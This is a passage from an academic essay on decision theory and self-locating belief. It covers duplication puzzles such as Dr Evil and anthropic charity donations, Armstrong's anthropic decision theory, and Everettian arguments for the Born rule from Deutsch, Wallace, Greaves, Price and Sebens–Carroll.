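Irene should press C. She can't discover this by asking what each button does for her, because she has a 1/2 chance of getting the vaccine that works whichever button she presses. "I get vaccine A" has no utility by itself, because Irene would rather have whichever vaccine the other woman doesn't get.

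Irene's preferences conflict with independence if we treat "I am the original" as an event with probability *p* and "I get vaccine A" as a prize. Button C then gives her A with probability *p* and B otherwise, and she prefers this to getting B either way. In both options, she gets B if she is the copy. By independence, her preference should stay the same if both options instead give her A in that case, so she should prefer getting A either way to getting B with probability *p* and A otherwise. She doesn't, because giving the two of them different vaccines is certain to protect one of them, while giving both A might protect neither.

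No assignment of utilities to the separate vaccinations can fix this. Suppose the original's vaccine contributes an amount *f* to the chance of success and the copy's contributes an amount *g*. Then we need

f(A) + g(A) = 1/2 and f(B) + g(B) = 1/2

f(A) + g(B) = 1 and f(B) + g(A) = 1

The four terms add up to 1 according to the first line and 2 according to the second.

One commenter thought that Dai had misdescribed the situation. He said that being in a different place is a different state of the world, so Irene can calculate each state's utility separately. Dai answered that a single world contains both copies. The commenter's objection fails as stated, because the equations rule out separate utilities, but it works if an outcome specifies what both women get. Button C then leads for certain to an outcome in which one gets A and the other gets B, and Irene can rank the buttons by expected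 utility without violating any axiom. It was debatable whether Maya could save her preferences by redescribing the outcomes, but Irene has a better case because her goal concerned both women from the start.

But once the outcomes cover both women, *p* doesn't affect the decision, because each button has the same outcome whether Irene is the original or the copy. Another commenter rewrote the game for two strangers in numbered rooms who don't know their own numbers. Each can press "1", "2" or "my room number", and both win $100 if they choose different numbers. They should obviously press the third button, and the commenter asked what was interesting about that. Dai replied that the solution never uses the probability of being in either room. He had wanted to know what such probabilities mean, and he suspected that only a wider decision theory could give them a meaning.

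They can still be useful when the payoffs at different places add up. In another example from the discussion, someone enters a room twice and forgets the first visit before the second. Button X pays $100 with probability *p* on each visit. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but it can pay only once. Always pressing X is worth 200*p*, and always pressing Y is worth 150(2*p* − *p*²), so X is better if *p* is above 2/3. Y's chance of paying on the present visit is only *p*(1 − *p*/2), since this may be the second visit and Y may have paid already, so preferring X doesn't violate independence even though $150 is better than $100. With this chance, the values of the two visits add up to the value of the policy. Irene can't make a similar correction, because the value of one woman's vaccine depends on which vaccine the other gets.

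### Ten people and one donation

The example of the strangers in numbered rooms suggests that Dai's game doesn't need copies. A problem from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh makes this clearer, because it involves ten ordinary people who know who they are and forget nothing. They all want to raise money for a charity. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one person at random to be a decider, and if tails, he picks nine. He tells each person only whether she is a decider, then asks the deciders to say "yes" or "no". If they disagree, he gives the charity nothing.

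| Deciders' answer | Donation after heads | Donation after tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| no | $700 | $700 | $700 |

They agree beforehand to say "no". Then the organiser tells one of them, Priya, that she is a decider. Nine people hear this after tails and only one after heads, so she raises her credence in tails from 1/2 to 9/10. If she expects any other deciders to answer as she does, "yes" now seems to be worth

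0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910

and "no" is still worth $700. But if every decider reasons this way, the charity gets only $550 on average.

Priya's credence is correct. Suppose an outsider looks into one room at random and then answers for the whole group. If he sees a decider, he should say "yes", which is worth $910. If he doesn't, heads is 90% likely, so he should say "no", which is worth $700. He is equally likely to see a decider or not, so his policy is worth $805 before the toss. The outsider can use what he sees because he would have answered differently if he had seen something else. But the group's answer always comes from someone who knows she is a decider, so a rule of saying "yes" when one is a decider produces "yes" whether the coin lands heads or tails.

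The conflict arises because Priya assumes that the other deciders' answers vary with hers. If she takes their answers as fixed, she should match them. If the others would say "no", a "yes" from her would reduce the donation from $700 to $100 after heads and to nothing after tails. If they would say "yes", the expected donation is $910 if she says "yes" and only 0.1 × $700 = $70 if she says "no". Unanimous "yes" and unanimous "no" are both stable, like Nora's two definite policies. A causal theorist can therefore update on being a decider and still keep the agreement, as long as she expects the others to keep it.

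Priya arrives at the figure of $910 by combining her updated credence with the assumption that everyone answers alike. This counts the extra deciders after tails twice, once in her credence and again when she credits her answer with the whole donation. An evidential thirder makes the same mistake about Sleeping Beauty's bets.

She can remove the double counting by dividing each donation by the number of deciders who bring it about. Her share is then worth

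yes: 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110

no: 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

so she says "no". These figures are one fifth of $550 and $700. Updating gave tails nine times as much weight as heads, and dividing the donation by nine cancels this.

Dividing is correct only because the organiser makes a single donation. Suppose he instead paid each decider the full sum to keep, and each cared only about her own money. Before the toss, Priya has a 9/20 chance of being a decider after tails and a 1/20 chance of being one after heads. An agreement to say "yes" is worth 9/20 × $1,000 + 1/20 × $100 = $455 to her, and an agreement to say "no" is worth 1/2 × $700 = $350. All ten would agree on "yes", and learning that she is a decider would give Priya no reason to change her mind. The coin, the evidence and the link between the answers are the same as before, but the best policy changes because the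 people want different things.

### Anthropic decision theory

Stuart Armstrong (2011) builds a theory on this dependence in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. ("Anthropic" reasoning takes account of one's own existence and place in the world.) Credences alone don't determine what Priya or Beauty should do, since the answer also depends on how much responsibility each chooser takes for a joint decision. In *Anthropics*, Armstrong (2016) criticizes discussions of such problems for putting too much weight on probabilities and neglecting whether the copies regard their decisions as linked. His theory therefore replaces self-locating credences with the probabilities that an outside observer would give to each possible world. It also takes into account what the agents want and which combinations of decisions are possible.

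For identical agents, he relies on three principles:

- Consistency over time: an agent can commit herself to a later decision, unless her later self won't remember the commitment or will want something else.
- Irrelevant outside details: agents should make the same decision in two problems with the same choices, results and probabilities, however the problems came about.
- Irrelevant inside details: agents should also make the same decision if the possible combinations of decisions are the same and give each agent the same utilities.

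The second principle covers copies with no past. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates two identical women, Beauty and Snow White, in separate rooms. If it lands heads, it creates only one of them, each with equal probability. Every woman it creates may buy a ticket for £*x* that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Nobody existed beforehand to give them instructions, but they can do what a common predecessor would have told them to do. The highest price Beauty should pay depends on what she cares about:

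| What Beauty values | Heads, only Beauty exists (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| their total gain | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | 2/3 |
| their average gain | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |
| her own gain, with physical identity | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | 2/3 |
| her own gain, with psychological identity | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |

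The last two rows both describe a selfish Beauty. If she is physically selfish, she doesn't care about a world where the machine created only Snow White. If she is psychologically selfish, she regards whichever woman exists after heads as herself, because that woman has the same mind. After tails, however, she cares only about her own ticket. Armstrong suspects that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would have reason to do so.

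If Beauty cares about the average and includes *N* other people in it, her highest price becomes 2(1 + *N*)/(4 + 3*N*). This is 1/2 when *N* = 0 and 4/7 when *N* = 1, and it approaches 2/3 as *N* grows. Her bets can therefore look like a halver's or a thirder's without any change in what she believes about the coin.

Armstrong extends the theory to agents who aren't identical by defining a linking, which is a restriction on the combinations of decisions they might make. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. If Priya and the other deciders believe that they will all answer alike, each compares $550 with $700 and says "no", so they do answer alike. An agent follows anthropic decision theory if she accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the outside observer's probabilities.

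Agents can sometimes rely on acting alike even if they aren't alike in every respect. Suppose two women are each deciding whether to buy a ticket for a common cause, and each has a 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. They can still rely on acting alike if the price is below about 67p or above about 72p. At 68p they can't, because if both believed they would act alike, one who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse.

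Armstrong thinks there is a good case that the principles for identical agents are requirements of rationality. He is more cautious about extending them to agents in different positions. Those agents may disagree over who should get most of the benefit from cooperating, so the theory needs an agreed way of dividing it.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Copies in the same position don't have to bargain, but they can still want different things. Suppose Irene plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her copy. Each gains 2 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the other gains 3.

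A causal theorist tells Irene to defect, since defecting gains her 1 more whatever her copy does. For an evidential theorist, the choice depends on the probability *r* that the copy will choose as Irene does. Cooperating is worth 2*r* − (1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 1 and defecting is worth 3(1 − *r*), so she should cooperate if *r* is above 2/3. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating, and an exact copy is its easiest case, since the two women almost certainly run the same procedure.

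Armstrong gets cooperation by linking the two women's choices. If both believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If both believe they will choose differently, each defects in the hope of gaining 3, so they choose alike and the belief is false. A causal theorist can object that this reasoning already assumes an evidential connection between the choices. Armstrong answers that selfish agents would want everyone to follow his third principle, which we can see as a deal among them. This gives Irene a reason to want her copy to follow the principle, but a causal theorist will still deny that it gives her a reason to follow it herself.

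The theories disagree only because the women are selfish. If each cared about their combined gain, a causal theorist would also recommend cooperating, because it would add 2 to the total whatever the other woman did.

Identical copies can prefer different outcomes even though nothing in their minds differs. Armstrong compares them with two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Their principle has the same wording, but in a war between their countries they want different sides to win. Similarly, Irene and her copy both want as much as possible for "me", so Irene would most like to defect while her copy cooperates, and her copy would like the reverse.

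So selfish copies don't share one preference ranking, even if a single decision determines what both of them do. In the vaccine game, Irene and her copy shared a goal, so she had no reason to want her copy to choose differently.

Duplication can also create conflict. The day before she is copied, Irene may care equally about everyone who will wake up remembering her life, and want them all to cooperate. Once she and her copy exist, each may care only about herself. Armstrong's principle of consistency doesn't apply, because it makes an exception for later selves with different preferences. Like Ulysses, Irene would do well to bind her successors if she could.

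### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Selfish copies have a further problem if the same act affects each of them differently, because each needs to know which one she is. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines that Dr Evil is safe in his base on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message that it has built an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

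According to Elga, Dr Evil should think it equally likely that he is Dr Evil and that he is the duplicate, and he should surrender because his plan isn't worth the risk of torture. Elga's general principle is that if several people in one world are in subjectively indistinguishable states, any of them who knows this should give equal credence to being each of them. The principle applies to brains in vats only if you believe that your own world contains one in the same state as you, so it doesn't generally imply that you are as likely to be a deluded brain in a vat as an ordinary person.

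To defend the principle, Elga describes a man called Al. While he sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. Al and his duplicate then wake in the same state of mind. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes:

1. It should be 10%.
2. It should be 10% on the supposition that he is Al, since the researchers made the duplicate whichever way the coin landed.
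3. It should also be 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

"Tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al", by the second claim. "Tails and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al", by the third. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since their total probability is 90%, each has a probability of 45%. "Heads and I am Al" has a ninth of that, 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate".

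The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a case in which the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake if it lands tails. The man who wakes knew that someone would wake in exactly this state however the coin landed. Elga infers that this man has learnt nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) rejects this inference. The man who wakes knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no idea how likely he is to be Al, he may also have no idea how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Weatherson compares a case in which Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows nothing about the horses, but she hears that Mack's horse has won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse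 2 won. Her credence that it landed on 2 was exactly 1/6. She has no reason to raise or lower it, but that isn't a reason to keep it at 1/6, and it may now be as vague as her opinion of the horse.

Elga's inference also seems to depend on the equality he wants to prove. Suppose Al thinks that, when both men wake, he is twice as likely to be Al as the duplicate. In the case where only one wakes, he should then give heads a probability of

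(0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 18%

and it remains at 10% only if he started by treating the two possibilities as equally likely.

Weatherson objects more generally that Elga treats uncertainty as if it were a known risk. A roulette player has good reason to give each number the same precise probability, but Al has no evidence about whether he is the original or the duplicate. Weatherson would represent Al's credence that he is the original by a range, such as 20% to 80%, and use the same range for his credence that he is the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without setting both at 50%. It also gives Dr Evil less guidance, since the best act may vary across the range.

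Precise equal credences also cause trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. If each has a serial number, someone who doesn't know hers must give every particular number a credence of zero. These credences add up to zero, though she is certain to have some number. Weatherson adds a case with no actual infinity. A villain rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he replaces him with two duplicates, rolls once for both, and continues this way until a 6 comes up and he tortures everyone in that round. Any prisoner who reads the rules should give torture a probability of 1/6, the chance of a 6 on the next roll. But if the process stops after three rounds, the villain tortures four of the seven prisoners, and whenever it stops, he has tortured more than half. Equal credences therefore also seem to support a probability above 1/2.

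Elga is himself uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on a race to create duplicates of Dr Evil. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in the same state as his, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. He would then think that he was probably one of those brains, and refuse to surrender. The Defense Force could respond by creating thousands more that would be tortured if they refused.

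Dr Evil's surrender after reading the message also conflicts with his earlier plans. Before the message, he may care only about the man in the moon base and want that man to ignore all such threats. If he had cared equally about any future duplicates, and thought torture worse than losing his plan, he would have planned to surrender from the start.

### Keeping one's beliefs after duplication

On Elga's view, Dr Evil loses confidence in something he rightly believed, without learning anything he would earlier have counted as evidence against it. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, thinks Dr Evil should stay confident that he is Dr Evil. Schwarz's example is a woman who spends a week building a duplicate of her brain in a vat. On Monday she is confident that she isn't a brain in a vat. On Friday she switches the duplicate on. If her evidence is what she and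 the duplicate have in common, such as their experiences and apparent memories, it no longer favours her being the woman over her being the duplicate. But she knew on Monday that she would switch it on and didn't take this as a reason to doubt who she was. She should therefore keep her belief, even though her present evidence no longer supports it.

He gives further reasons for this. If she becomes unsure who she is, she also loses true beliefs about her childhood, and she could have foreseen this. Someone could also use duplication to deceive herself. For example, a woman with a suspicious lump in her neck could have someone make 100 copies of her whose lumps are harmless. If she then gave equal credence to being the original and to being each of the copies, she would be at least 99% confident that her lump was harmless.

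A bookmaker can also take advantage of her. Suppose she duplicates her whole body. On Monday, the bookmaker sells her a bet for $0.90 that pays $1 if she once went to school. On Saturday, when she is unsure whether she is the original, he sells her another for $0.40 that pays $1 if she didn't. She pays $1.30 altogether and gets $1 back.

This Dutch book depends on whose money we count. The bookmaker may also offer the second bet to the duplicate, who never went to school. She pays $0.40 and receives $1, so she gains $0.60 while the original loses $0.30. If they share an account, they are $0.30 richer. Schwarz acknowledges that the bookmaker may not profit overall, and he stipulates that the original cares only about her own net worth. The loss is then hers, but she still can't recognise the bad bet on Saturday if she can't tell whether she is the original. Schwarz would say that she knew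 she was the original on Monday and had no good reason to lose that knowledge.

Someone could also try to defend her confidence, while keeping the link between belief and evidence, by saying that only the original has genuine memories of school. Schwarz answers with a case where this doesn't help. You and your friend Pedro fall asleep before a coin toss with a 99% chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 people and leaves you unchanged. If it lands tails, the machine splits you into 99 people and leaves Pedro unchanged. Either way, 100 people wake in identical rooms. You wake and notice that you have your own memories and not Pedro's. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

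If you give each room the same credence, your chance of not being a Pedro is 1/100 after heads and 99/100 after tails. Given that you aren't a Pedro, heads and tails are then equally likely, because 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99. Schwarz thinks you should stay 99% confident in heads, since you learnt nothing on waking that you would earlier have taken as evidence about the coin. If only someone who hasn't split can have genuine memories of falling asleep, then having them would make you certain of heads, which Schwarz also thinks is wrong.

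Schwarz's answer doesn't require any of the 99 people to be identical with you. Hedden used duplicates to argue that rational belief can't depend on personal identity, and concluded that it doesn't depend on past beliefs either. Schwarz accepts the first point but not the conclusion. We can ask how one state of belief should develop out of another, whether or not the same person has both. He also denies that a rule for changing beliefs requires the later person to look up her old ones, since the rule governs the process that leads from one state to the next. A creature made by stitching together one-second segments of different rational people would be coherent at every moment, but we wouldn't recognise it as a rational agent.

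We still need to know which later states count as successors of an earlier one. Schwarz says that everyone who comes out of the machine is a successor and that the artificial brain isn't, though he admits that the second claim isn't obvious.

Even if he is right about the credence, it doesn't settle how your successors should bet. Suppose someone offers each of them a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Before you fall asleep, you choose the price *c* up to which they should buy. If they will pool their money and you care about the total, the policy of buying at *c* is worth

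0.99(1 − *c*) − 0.01 × 99*c* = 0.99 − 1.98*c*

so they should pay at most $0.50. If you care about their average gain, it is worth 0.99(1 − *c*) − 0.01*c* = 0.99 − *c*, and they should pay up to $0.99. Schwarz remarks that it isn't entirely clear how to count your profits and losses after tails. If you care about the total, you should tell your successors to turn down a ticket at $0.60, even if each of them wakes up 99% confident that it will pay.

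## Histories that branch and all exist

In Schwarz's example, a coin toss decides which of two people a machine splits, and only one result of the toss happens. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which something like this splitting goes on all the time, and every possible result happens.

Suppose Vera measures a particle that quantum mechanics describes as a combination of two states, "up" and "down". Each state has an amplitude, a number whose squared size measures its share of the combination, and the shares add up to 1. Vera's device only ever shows her one result. Textbook quantum mechanics explains this with an extra rule, the Born rule, under which only one result occurs, with a probability equal to its squared amplitude. Everett dropped the claim that only one result occurs. The theory's basic equation then implies that the device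 and Vera become part of the combination, with Vera seeing the device show "up" in one part and "down" in the other. The two parts almost immediately stop affecting each other, a process called decoherence, so the people in each seem to live in a single ordinary world. Everettians call these parts branches, and a branch's squared amplitude is its weight. Nothing in this process is random, so someone who knew the whole state could predict every branch.

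The usual rationale for independence was that nobody receives two of a lottery's prizes. But if Vera bets on "up", one of her successors collects the winnings and another pays for the losing bet, and both are real. So she can't justify ignoring one prize when she evaluates the other by saying that at most one of them will be actual. Her position is closer to that of Irene, whose vaccine mattered because of what the other woman got. An Everettian who thinks Vera should still maximise expected utility needs a different argument.

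### Deutsch's symmetry argument

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, tried to show that a rational agent who accepts quantum mechanics without the Born rule will still choose as if the rule were true. His simplest case has two branches of equal weight. Suppose Vera receives a payoff worth 10 if she sees "up" and 2 if she sees "down", and the game is worth V to her. Deutsch assumes that utilities add, so reducing both payoffs by 12 reduces the game's value by 12. He also assumes a zero-sum rule, which says that playing the banker, who pays out 10 or 2, is worth −V.

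With both payoffs reduced by 12, Vera gets −2 on "up" and −10 on "down". This is the banker's game with the branches swapped, and the swap makes no difference because the branches have equal weight. Therefore V − 12 = −V, so V is 6, the average of the two original payoffs.

Deutsch reduces unequal weights to equal ones. If "up" has a weight of 2/3, a further measurement can divide it into two branches of weight 1/3 each, which makes three equal branches. To value games with more than two branches, he assumes that replacing any part of a game with something of equal value doesn't change the value of the whole. This assumption is close to the substitution form of independence in the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof, so the argument doesn't derive independence from physics.

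*Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (Barnum, Caves and colleagues, 1999) objected that the derivation fails because it includes hidden probabilistic assumptions. The zero-sum rule does exclude Maya's attitude to risk. With the weights we gave her earlier, Buchak's formula gives an even chance of 1 or 0 a value of 0.375. It gives the banker's side, an even chance of −1 or 0, a value of −0.625. These values sum to −0.25, but the rule requires zero.

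### Wallace's axioms

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, rebuilt the argument on explicit axioms. These are the ones that constrain preferences:

- Ordering: the agent can rank all the available acts, and her ranking is transitive.
- Diachronic consistency: if each successor, in her own branch, would prefer one continuation to another, then the agent before the split prefers the plan made up of the preferred continuations.
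- Branching indifference: the agent doesn't care about splitting as such. If a measurement leaves all her successors with the reward she already had, she doesn't mind whether it takes place.
- State supervenience: her preferences between acts depend only on the physical state in which the acts leave her branch.
- Microstate indifference: she doesn't care about microscopic differences that make no difference at the everyday scale.
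- Continuity: if she prefers one act to another, a small enough change to either doesn't reverse this.

Wallace also assumes that many acts are available, including acts that erase the record of a result.

Suppose "up" and "down" have equal weights, and Vera can have a reward placed on either. Whichever she chooses, each successor can erase the record of the result and keep whatever she received. Branching indifference implies that the successors don't mind the erasure, and diachronic consistency implies that Vera doesn't mind it in advance. Both choices then lead to the same physical state, so state supervenience implies that she is indifferent between them.

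If the reward is on a branch of weight 2/3, the successor there can make an idle measurement that splits her into two branches of weight 1/3, and again she doesn't mind. The result matches a three-way measurement with the reward on two of the three branches. By repeating such steps, Wallace shows that only the total weight of each reward matters.

The last stage resembles the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If a successor receives a middling reward, there is a further split between the best and worst rewards that she likes exactly as much. By diachronic consistency, Vera can replace the middling reward with that split without changing the value of her plan. The original proof uses independence to justify this substitution.

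Each stage takes an attitude that a successor has after the split and attributes it to Vera before the split, so the proof requires Vera and her successors to share preferences. Wallace defends this requirement by saying that to accept a conflict of interest with one's successors is "to cease to see them as the same person". He allows for occasional conflicts, such as when someone asks a friend to stop him ordering a third glass of wine. Someone might also make a copy of himself and force it to do an unpleasant job, which would be callous but not irrational. But in an Everettian universe people branch trillions of times a second, and Wallace argues that no one could act if every split created a conflict.

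This is a good reason for Vera and her successors to want the same things, but the proof also requires state supervenience, which makes each successor's preferences depend only on her own branch. This is the separability that the resolute Maya rejected. Suppose each of Allais's hundred tickets wins in a different branch, and the branches have equal weight. A successor who knows only that she is among the first eleven must make the same choice between the million and G whether the other 89 successors have a million or nothing. Diachronic consistency then requires Vera to rank A against B as she ranks C against D.

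If Vera and all her successors cared about the whole collection of branches, they could have Allais preferences without conflicting with one another, and Wallace's point about agency would not count against those preferences. But each successor would have to know what the others, who still exist, had received, whereas Maya only had to remember a risk that was over.

An earlier part of Mandolesi's *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) identified some formal problems in the proof and suggested corrections. The later part (2018) argues more broadly that Wallace's central concepts are ambiguous, and that he seems to rely on incompatible interpretations of them to justify different axioms. Mandolesi concludes that the result doesn't show that it would be rational for Everettians to follow the Born rule.

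### Counting the branches

A simpler rule would ignore the weights and give every branch an equal share. An example adapted from *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll 2014) shows how this rule fails. Vera's device measures a particle whose two results have equal weight. If the result is "up", a second device then measures another particle, which she doesn't care about. She hasn't looked at either device.

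| | After the first measurement | After the second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| number of branches | 2 | 3 |
| share of "down", counting branches | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| weight of "down" | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose Vera counts branches, and a dealer offers her a ticket that pays $60 on "down". After the first measurement, she will pay $30 for it. After the second, she values it at $20 and will sell it back at that price. All three of her successors are then $10 poorer, although nothing has happened that affects what the ticket pays.

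She can avoid this loss by counting the final branches from the start, but Wallace points out a problem with this. Suppose a reward worth *r* goes to whoever sees "up". Without the second measurement, Vera values this at *r*/2. With it, she values it at 2*r*/3, because two of her three successors get the reward. Before the split she would give up as much as *r*/6 to make sure the second measurement takes place, though the successor who has to carry it out doesn't care whether it does. Vera violates either diachronic consistency or branching indifference. She also has no obvious place to stop counting, because the branches keep splitting.

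Wallace's more basic objection is that there is no such thing as the number of branches. Decoherence separates them only approximately, and how many we find depends on how finely we choose to divide the state. In his view, Vera can conclude from the theory only that she will have some successors who see "up" and some who see "down".

Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, thinks it goes too far to say that there is no fact about how many branches exist, because then the question of how many people exist would have no true answer either. The number of branches could instead be vague, as baldness is. People can prefer not to be bald despite the borderline cases, and they could likewise prefer more branches to fewer. Wilson also questions whether that preference would be unreasonable. If God offered to create distant copies of our solar system full of reasonably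 happy people, many theories of population ethics would give us a reason to accept, and extra branches also contain extra people.

Wallace says that nobody could act on such a preference, since branching is uncontrollable and happens everywhere. Wilson replies that our choices may affect how much branching occurs, because chaotic processes are a main source of it and we can influence where they occur. If so, Vera might have a reason to want more successors. But this wouldn't make equal shares a good substitute for probabilities, and the dealer could still take her $10.

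### Caring about each successor

The weights avoid these problems, but it is unclear what they measure if every result is certain to happen. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) argues that Vera has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement. She knows that she will see "up" and that she will see "down", although no successor will see both. Following Parfit, Greaves holds that what matters in a person's future is that later people have the right similarities and causal connections to that person. Each of Vera's successors has them, so she should care about each as her future self, and the weights measure how much she should care.

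Vera can use this to decide how much to pay for a bet. Both successors pay for a ticket that returns $1 on "up", but only one collects. If she cares about that successor to degree *p*, she should pay up to *p* dollars. Greaves also adapts the Dutch book argument for conditionalisation. If Vera plans to revise her beliefs in any other way, a bookmaker can usually arrange bets that leave her poorer on every branch, which is as bad for her as losing whatever happens.

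Without uncertainty, however, Greaves finds it hard to justify Deutsch's tacit premise that Vera shouldn't care how a device carries out a given measurement. She therefore suggests that Everettians accept, more or less as a basic principle, that one should care about successors in proportion to their weights. The proofs then show that this attitude is coherent, but they no longer persuade someone who doesn't share it.

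On this account, one agent decides before the split, and several people, all her future selves, live with the results. But knowing how much Vera cares about each of them doesn't tell us how to combine their interests. Parents who love two children equally may still refuse to make one miserable for a larger gain to the other.

### One for everyone or three for half

Suppose "up" and "down" have equal weights and Vera has two options. The first gives 1 to each of Vera's successors. The second gives 3 to the successor who sees "up" and nothing to the other. The weighted sums are 1 and 1.5, so if the payoffs are utilities, the second option has the higher expected utility under the Born rule. Is it irrational to choose the first?

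Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, thinks not, because Vera is choosing for a group. He imagines that a shark has bitten off his leg and surgeons offer to replace it with a copy of the other one. He accepts a small risk of ending up worse off. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the copy's only leg, so the copy will wake up with no legs and be shown the consent form he remembers signing. Price is much less happy with this plan, and he isn't reassured to hear that the copy will be in a branch of very low weight.

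Wallace replies that Vera can express most of this concern in her utility function. If 1 and 3 measure how well off each successor is, and Vera's utility is the square root of that number, then the first option is worth 1 and the second is worth ½ × √3, or about 0.87. She therefore chooses the equal option while still following the Born rule.

This doesn't cover someone who cares about equality itself. Price considers leaving $1,000 to each of his seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody gets less under the second will, but many people would think it worse because it is unjust. Any utility function that depends only on the amount each child receives, and rises with each amount, ranks the second will higher.

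The same preference in Vera would conflict with diachronic consistency. Suppose both successors have 1, and the one who sees "up" can have another 1 without making anyone worse off. If Vera wants them to stay equal, she wants this successor to refuse. The successor would give up the extra 1 for the sake of a person she can't help, harm or even contact. If the successor cares only about her own branch, she will accept, and Vera would have to find a way to stop her.

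Vera could say that having 2 when one's counterpart has 1 is a different reward from just having 2. Wallace discusses a similar case that he attributes to Elga. A student prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in half her branches and history in the other half. If the successor who gets history would switch to physics given the chance, the student's preferences violate diachronic consistency. If she wouldn't, then history after such a split is a better reward for her than history without one, and the axioms still hold. Wallace admits that decision theory couldn't work if every reward depended on its circumstances like this, because it relies on comparing acts that offer the same reward. Maya's appeal to disappointment raised the same difficulty.

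Price reports that Greaves gave him a different answer in a panel discussion, which was that the recipients in problems of justice are different people, whereas all of Vera's successors are Vera. Price replies that decision theory is concerned with what the agent cares about when she chooses, whether or not the recipients are her. Suppose a dying man is dividing his goods fairly among some children and learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. Rationality doesn't require him to change his plan. Branching also differs from ordinary prudence. Someone who goes without this year to have more next year will enjoy the benefit herself, but the Vera who sees "down" never gets any part of the 3.

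Appealing to weight doesn't help in this example, since the two weights are equal. For cases where they differ, Price asks why a successor with a low weight should matter less. In an ordinary gamble, we can discount the unlikely victim because we are confident that he won't exist. In a branching universe he certainly exists and suffers, so an Everettian needs some other reason to discount his pain. Price doesn't think that calling the weight a degree of care supplies one.

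An Everettian also cannot reject Price's view on the grounds that branches have no definite number, because Price distinguishes counting branches from giving every outcome the same kind of claim on us, however many branches contain it. But an absolute rule against letting any successor suffer would be hard to follow, because nearly everything Vera could do has a bad result in some branches of tiny weight. Wallace notes that such a rule violates continuity, though he thinks the theory could accommodate it by allowing infinite disutilities.

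Vera can therefore prefer 1 for everyone without making a mistake about the physics or her own interests. As Price points out, the Born rule is itself a way of ranking whole collections of branches, so its defenders can't object merely because she ranks them too. They have to show that each branch's contribution is independent of the others, but Wallace's axioms assume this.

### Restoring uncertainty

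If Vera could be uncertain which result she will get, the usual rationale for independence might apply again. Sebens and Carroll agree with Greaves that she has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement. But between the split and the moment she looks, there are two Veras in the same state of mind, and neither knows which branch she is in. Sebens and Carroll argue that each should divide her self-locating credence according to the branches' weights.

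The argument relies on the principle that Vera's credence about one part of the world shouldn't depend on changes made only elsewhere. Suppose two displays show the result of a measurement whose two branches have equal weight. The first shows a heart in one branch and a diamond in the other, while the second shows a club with the heart and a spade with the diamond. Rewiring the second display to show the spade with the heart and the club with the diamond changes how the displays match up, but it shouldn't change Vera's credence about either display by itself.

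1. In the original wiring, the first branch is the one with the heart. Her credence in a heart is the same in both wirings.
2. In the new wiring, the heart and the spade are in the same branch, so her credences in them are equal.
3. Her credence in a spade is also the same in both wirings, and in the original wiring the spade is in the second branch.

Vera's credences in the two original branches are therefore equal. The principle also prevents the change in credence that caused a problem for branch counting. Her question doesn't involve the second device, so her credence in "down" stays at 1/2 when that device splits the other branch.

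The equations don't determine how many Veras exist before she looks. We can write the same quantum state as one Vera beside a divided device or as two Veras, each with a device. Sebens and Carroll choose the second description and use it in their derivation.

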